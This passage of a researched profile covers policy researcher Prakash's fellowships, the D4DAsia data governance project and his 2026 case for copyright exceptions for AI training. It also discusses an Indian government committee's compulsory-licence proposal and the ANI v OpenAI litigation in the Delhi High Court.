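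The WIPO example only partly supports his argument, because only governments vote in that UN agency, and the treaty for blind readers succeeded because Brazil, India and other states pushed for it. The example is good evidence for open negotiations, but it doesn't show that governments should give up the final decision.

### Fellowships and honours

Prakash was one of six Internet Freedom Fellows in 2012. The US government paid for the programme, and its mission to the UN in Geneva ran it. According to the U.S. Mission Geneva's *Internet Freedom Fellows 2012 (IFF)* (2012), the programme lasted from 19 to 29 June and took the fellows to Geneva, Washington and Silicon Valley. They met officials, activists and technology companies, and spoke at the UN and at Georgetown and Stanford universities. The award doesn't seem to have softened his view of American policy, since he gave his speech attacking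 the US position at WIPO ten months later.

His connection with Yale lasted much longer. He was an Access to Knowledge Fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, which researches law and technology. He doesn't mention the post in his CV of about 2013, but Srivastava listed it in February 2014 and he still held it in 2015. By 2019 he had become an affiliated fellow, according to New America. These dates come from biographies and a magazine profile, not from Yale.

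Prakash's Yale fellowship led to a book, *Global censorship* (Prakash, Rizk and Affonso Souza, 2014), which followed a 2012 conference at Yale and collects studies of nine countries. He describes himself as the lead editor. He also wrote the chapter on India and co-wrote the introduction with Margot Kaminski.

In 2019 he was an India-U.S. Fellow at New America, where he studied how India's parliament keeps its records. Indian legislators usually vote by voice, and the chair judges which side has won. Unless a member demands a formal count, there is no record of how each person voted, so voters can't check what their representative did. Prakash planned to research why this happens, whether and how it should change, and whether open standards could improve parliamentary and court records. New America confirms the fellowship and the topic but names no resulting publication.

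Prakash was also the legal lead at Creative Commons India, the local branch of the organisation whose reuse licences CIS had been sceptical about in 2008. Biographies from 2015 and 2019 list the post but not when he started or what he did, and Creative Commons hasn't confirmed that he held it.

Forbes India put Prakash on its first "30 under 30" list in February 2014, when he was 28. In the accompanying profile, Srivastava quotes Gautam John, of the education charity Akshara Foundation, as saying of Prakash's work, "There is no one doing that work." This is generous, since many people had worked on the Marrakesh Treaty alone.

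## What has he done since 2018, and what does he say about AI and copyright?

Prakash was a policy director at CIS until 2018, according to *About me* and his LIRNEasia biography. He doesn't give the month or his reason for leaving. He is now principal consultant at Anekaanta, which he calls "a law and policy advisory", and a policy fellow at LIRNEasia.

At LIRNEasia he is co-principal investigator of the research project "Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia" (D4DAsia). In February 2026 he used its findings to argue in The Hindu that India should change its copyright law to allow AI training.

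### The D4DAsia project

D4DAsia researchers study how governments collect, store, share and protect data. They look at informal practice as well as written law, according to LIRNEasia's *Data Governance* page. The International Development Research Centre, a corporation owned by the Canadian government, funds their work.

The project compares India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand. Researchers wrote reports on individual countries, and LIRNEasia then drew on the research for a regional synthesis report. The Sri Lankan report, for example, starts with the country's constitution and system of government, then covers the laws that open up data or let it move between systems and across borders, and then the laws that restrict it. LIRNEasia's *D4DAsia Archives* also include a report on South Korea, which covers only data protection.

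The common finding is that governments want to use data for development while protecting privacy and other rights, and that these aims often conflict. In Thailand, for example, the country researcher Jompon Pitaksantayothin wrote that a new data protection law had left officials confused about what they could still disclose under older transparency laws. In Pakistan, the researcher Muhammad Aslam Hayat found fragmented rules that favoured state control over citizens' rights.

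The Philippine constitution guarantees access to official information, but no comprehensive law puts the right into effect, so officials have a lot of discretion. The Daily Tribune's *Data governance seen as key to rights protection, transparency* adds that the government's open data portal isn't integrated with other official databases, and that no policy favours open software or open standards.

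Prakash presented the research at two events in 2025. LIRNEasia reports that on 23 April he gave an overview of the project at a forum in Pakistan and discussed privacy and open standards. On 28 October he spoke at an event in Jakarta on how Indonesia could let personal data go to the United States without weakening its own data protection law. He was probably also involved in the Manila forum of 12 September, which discussed the synthesis report, because LIRNEasia files its post about the forum under his name.

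### His argument about AI training

Training a language model requires copying huge amounts of text, most of it under copyright. In *India's moment to restore balance to copyright*, which The Hindu published on 19 February 2026 during an international AI summit in New Delhi, Prakash asks for two copyright exceptions to permit such copying. One is a text and data mining exception, which allows works to be copied for analysis by machines. The other is a general exception that courts could apply to new technologies.

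He begins with Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710, widely seen as the first copyright law, which gave authors 14 years of protection, renewable once. Authors had to register the book and deposit copies for libraries. Today protection is automatic and, he writes, lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. He concludes that copyright has grown far beyond its original purpose and now gets in the way of creating and sharing knowledge.

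The figure of 70 years is wrong for India, where Section 22 of the Copyright Act, 1957 protects a book for the author's life plus 60 years. Seventy is usual in the European Union and the United States. He also exaggerates when he writes that people's Instagram posts are protected "for centuries". If someone posts a picture at 20 and dies at 80, the Indian term ends about 120 years after the post.

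These mistakes don't weaken his point much, because 60 years after death is still a very long time. A bigger problem is that the length of the term has little to do with AI training. News agencies object to the use of recent articles, which even the 14-year term of 1710 would protect. The old registration rule is more relevant, because hardly anyone would register a blog post or a forum comment, and most of the web would therefore be free to use.

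His next premise is that machines don't use works the way people do, because a program treats a poem as "data" for statistical purposes instead of enjoying it as a reader would. He compares AI training to web search, since a search engine also has to copy as much of the web as it can. Japan's law explicitly allows uses that aren't meant for enjoying the ideas or feelings in a work. The EU and Singapore also have text and data mining exceptions, and Hong Kong and South Korea are working on theirs.

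The comparison with search works well for the copying but less well for the result, because a search engine sends readers to the original page, while a chatbot may give them an answer that replaces it. Prakash treats this as a separate question about AI outputs. That division is legally reasonable, but publishers mostly care about training because of what the trained model can do. He also lists the EU with Japan and Singapore without mentioning that EU law lets copyright holders opt out of commercial text and data mining.

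Drawing on evidence from D4DAsia, Prakash reports that the law makes both web search engines and AI training illegal in four of the seven countries. The four are Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan and Thailand. The Philippines and Sri Lanka have flexible "fair use" exceptions, and India has had a narrower exception since 2012 for "transient or incidental storage" in providing links, access or integration.

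"Illegal" is probably too strong, because Prakash infers illegality from the lack of a suitable exception and cites no court that has ruled against a search engine or an AI developer in any of the four. *Can Copyright Law still serve the public interest* (2026), the think tank LIRNEasia's own summary of the article, mentions only "legal uncertainty" in several countries. Prakash likewise thinks India's lack of a broad exception leaves the collection of training data under a "pall of legal uncertainty".

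He also argues that copyright exists to encourage creativity, not to protect creative jobs, and that it has never stopped artists from learning by studying and imitating others. Photography reduced the demand for portrait painters but made new kinds of art possible. He accepts that nobody knows what generative AI will do. If it harms artists, he would consider larger public grants for the arts or support for cooperatives, possibly paid for by taxes on large AI companies.

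This is the weakest part of the argument, because jobs and creativity are hard to separate. Copyright encourages people to write by letting them earn money from their work. If AI systems take over much of the market for news or illustration, fewer people will be able to afford to produce it, so creative work will be lost as well as jobs. Grants might make up for this, but he doesn't say how large they would need to be or who would receive them.

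Prakash also makes a narrower proposal, which India could adopt even if it rejected a general exception. He thinks copyright law should encourage people who release AI models and datasets under open licences, since they pay for the computing and let everyone else build on the result. He also thinks governments should compile good datasets of local material, and that the law should shield these from copyright claims, at least when developers use them to train open-source models.

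According to the note at the end of the article, he works with "think tanks, tech companies and universities", and the research had Canadian public funding through LIRNEasia. He doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether any would gain from the change he recommends. At CIS, he was campaigning for looser copyright long before AI training became a commercial issue, so it would be unfair to attribute his position to his clients.

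### The government committee's alternative

Two months before the article appeared, a government committee rejected the kind of exception he wanted. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up the committee in April 2025 and released the first part of its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) that December. Most of the technology companies and groups the committee consulted asked for a text and data mining exception with no conditions that copyright holders could invoke. Everyone it consulted from the content industry wanted voluntary licensing, in which a developer negotiates with each copyright holder, who can refuse.

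The committee rejected both. It thought an exception for commercial training would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation", and that negotiating licences would be too slow and expensive, particularly for start-ups. It also considered an exception with an opt-out, but decided this would mainly help large media companies. Small creators may not know they can opt out, and have no good way to check whether a developer has ignored their opt-out.

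By a majority, it recommended a compulsory licence with royalties:

- Developers could train on any copyrighted work that they had accessed lawfully. Owners could not refuse.
- In return, developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted works. A committee appointed by the government would set the rate, and courts could review it.
- A single non-profit body, made up of organisations that represent copyright holders, would collect the money.
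- Those organisations would pay it out to their own members and to anyone else who had registered their works for the purpose.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, dissented. Its representatives on the committee wanted an exception for both commercial and non-commercial mining. Under their proposal, owners of freely accessible web pages could opt out with a machine-readable notice, and owners of other material could opt out by contract.

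Prakash and the majority would both stop copyright holders from vetoing AI training, but they disagree about payment. Prakash doesn't mention the working paper in his article, so he never explains why training should be free when the government could require a royalty. He suggests taxing large AI companies, which would also move money from developers to creative people. But a tax would let the government support new work, while a royalty would go to the owners of existing work.

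He would have had some good arguments against the royalty. Revenue is hard to share among millions of authors when nobody can measure how much each text contributed to a model, and authors who don't register get nothing. His concern about open models is less of a problem for the scheme, since a developer who gives a model away has little or no revenue to share.

The proposal has not become law. The committee still has to deal with AI outputs, including who owns them and who is liable when they infringe copyright. It promised a second paper on this by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

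### ANI v OpenAI

In 2024 the news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the Delhi High Court for using its articles without permission. Associations of news publishers, book publishers and music companies applied to join the case. CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OPCO LLC* records that an Indian start-up, Flux Labs, intervened on OpenAI's side. Flux Labs argued that taking only the "non-expressive elements" of a text for training shouldn't count as infringement. This is close to Prakash's view that machines use works as data.

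ANI asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from using its content while the case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Indian copyright law applies, because OpenAI accessed ANI's content from India.
2. Storing the articles during training, even temporarily, involves the copyright holder's exclusive right to reproduce them. OpenAI therefore needed an exception.
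3. Section 52 of the Copyright Act permits "fair dealing" with a work for "private or personal use, including research". Training a model is a private process, and research includes machine learning as well as research by people.
4. The dealing was fair. Bansal considered whether the use had a specific purpose, whether it harmed the copyright owner and whether it served the public interest.
5. ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles, and ANI had not shown that the model had memorised them or that it had lost business.

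Prakash added that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if developers needed licences from many sources, Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. An injunction would also hurt Indian developers and the millions of people in India who use ChatGPT, many of them without paying.

The decision gave AI developers much of what Prakash had asked for, but on different grounds. Bansal treated copying by machines as subject to copyright, but excused it under an old research exception that Prakash hadn't discussed. The decision also raises doubt about the count of four countries where training is illegal, because judges elsewhere might apply ordinary research exceptions with similar wording to AI training.

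The ruling is provisional. As Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains, Bansal made these findings only to decide on the injunction, and they don't bind the court when it decides the case itself. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers not to read the order as permission to ignore copyright.

Aparajita Lath, an intellectual property lawyer, criticised the public interest test in Supreme Court Observer's *Public Interest, copyright and fair dealing*. She argues that Parliament already weighed the public interest when it wrote the exceptions in Section 52, and that earlier courts considered it through factors such as how much of a work someone used and the effect on its market. Making it a separate factor lets a judge approve any use that seems good for society. Whether AI benefits society is a broad policy question, separate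 from whether OpenAI dealt fairly with ANI's articles.

Her criticism is persuasive, and it partly applies to Prakash's proposal. A flexible general exception would also leave judges to decide which new uses are fair, and Indian High Courts have not agreed on a test even for the present law. A text and data mining exception would avoid most of this problem because Parliament would make the policy choice itself.

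ANI appealed, and on 15 September two judges of the same court told OpenAI to respond. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) summarises ANI's main argument, that Section 52 is a list of specific exceptions and that commercial use on this scale isn't "private or personal use". This objection is serious because OpenAI sells access to ChatGPT, and "private" is an odd word for a step in making a product that millions of people use.

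ANI made two further points, according to Bhavini Srivastava (2026), in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*. It argued that losing its content could hardly set back the development of AI, since OpenAI had told the court that this content was a tiny fraction of its training data. It also argued that OpenAI already pays publishers such as the Financial Times for news content, which it wouldn't need to do if all such use were fair dealing. The first point is good for ANI alone, but Bansal was also thinking about what would happen if every publisher could demand a licence. The second is less conclusive, because those deals cover distributing news as well as training on it.

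OpenAI has also challenged the ruling. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026) reports that in a filing of 21 November, OpenAI asked the court to overturn the finding that Indian law applies, arguing that it trains its models on servers abroad. ANI replied that the training begins with taking content from its website in India. The court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December 2026.

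Indian developers could be at a disadvantage if the judges accept both ANI's view of fair dealing and OpenAI's view of where the law applies. Foreign companies could then train on Indian news abroad without permission, while a company training its models in India would need licences. Parliament could remove that disadvantage by adopting the text and data mining exception that Prakash proposes. The committee's compulsory licence would let Indian developers use the same material, but they would have to pay for it.
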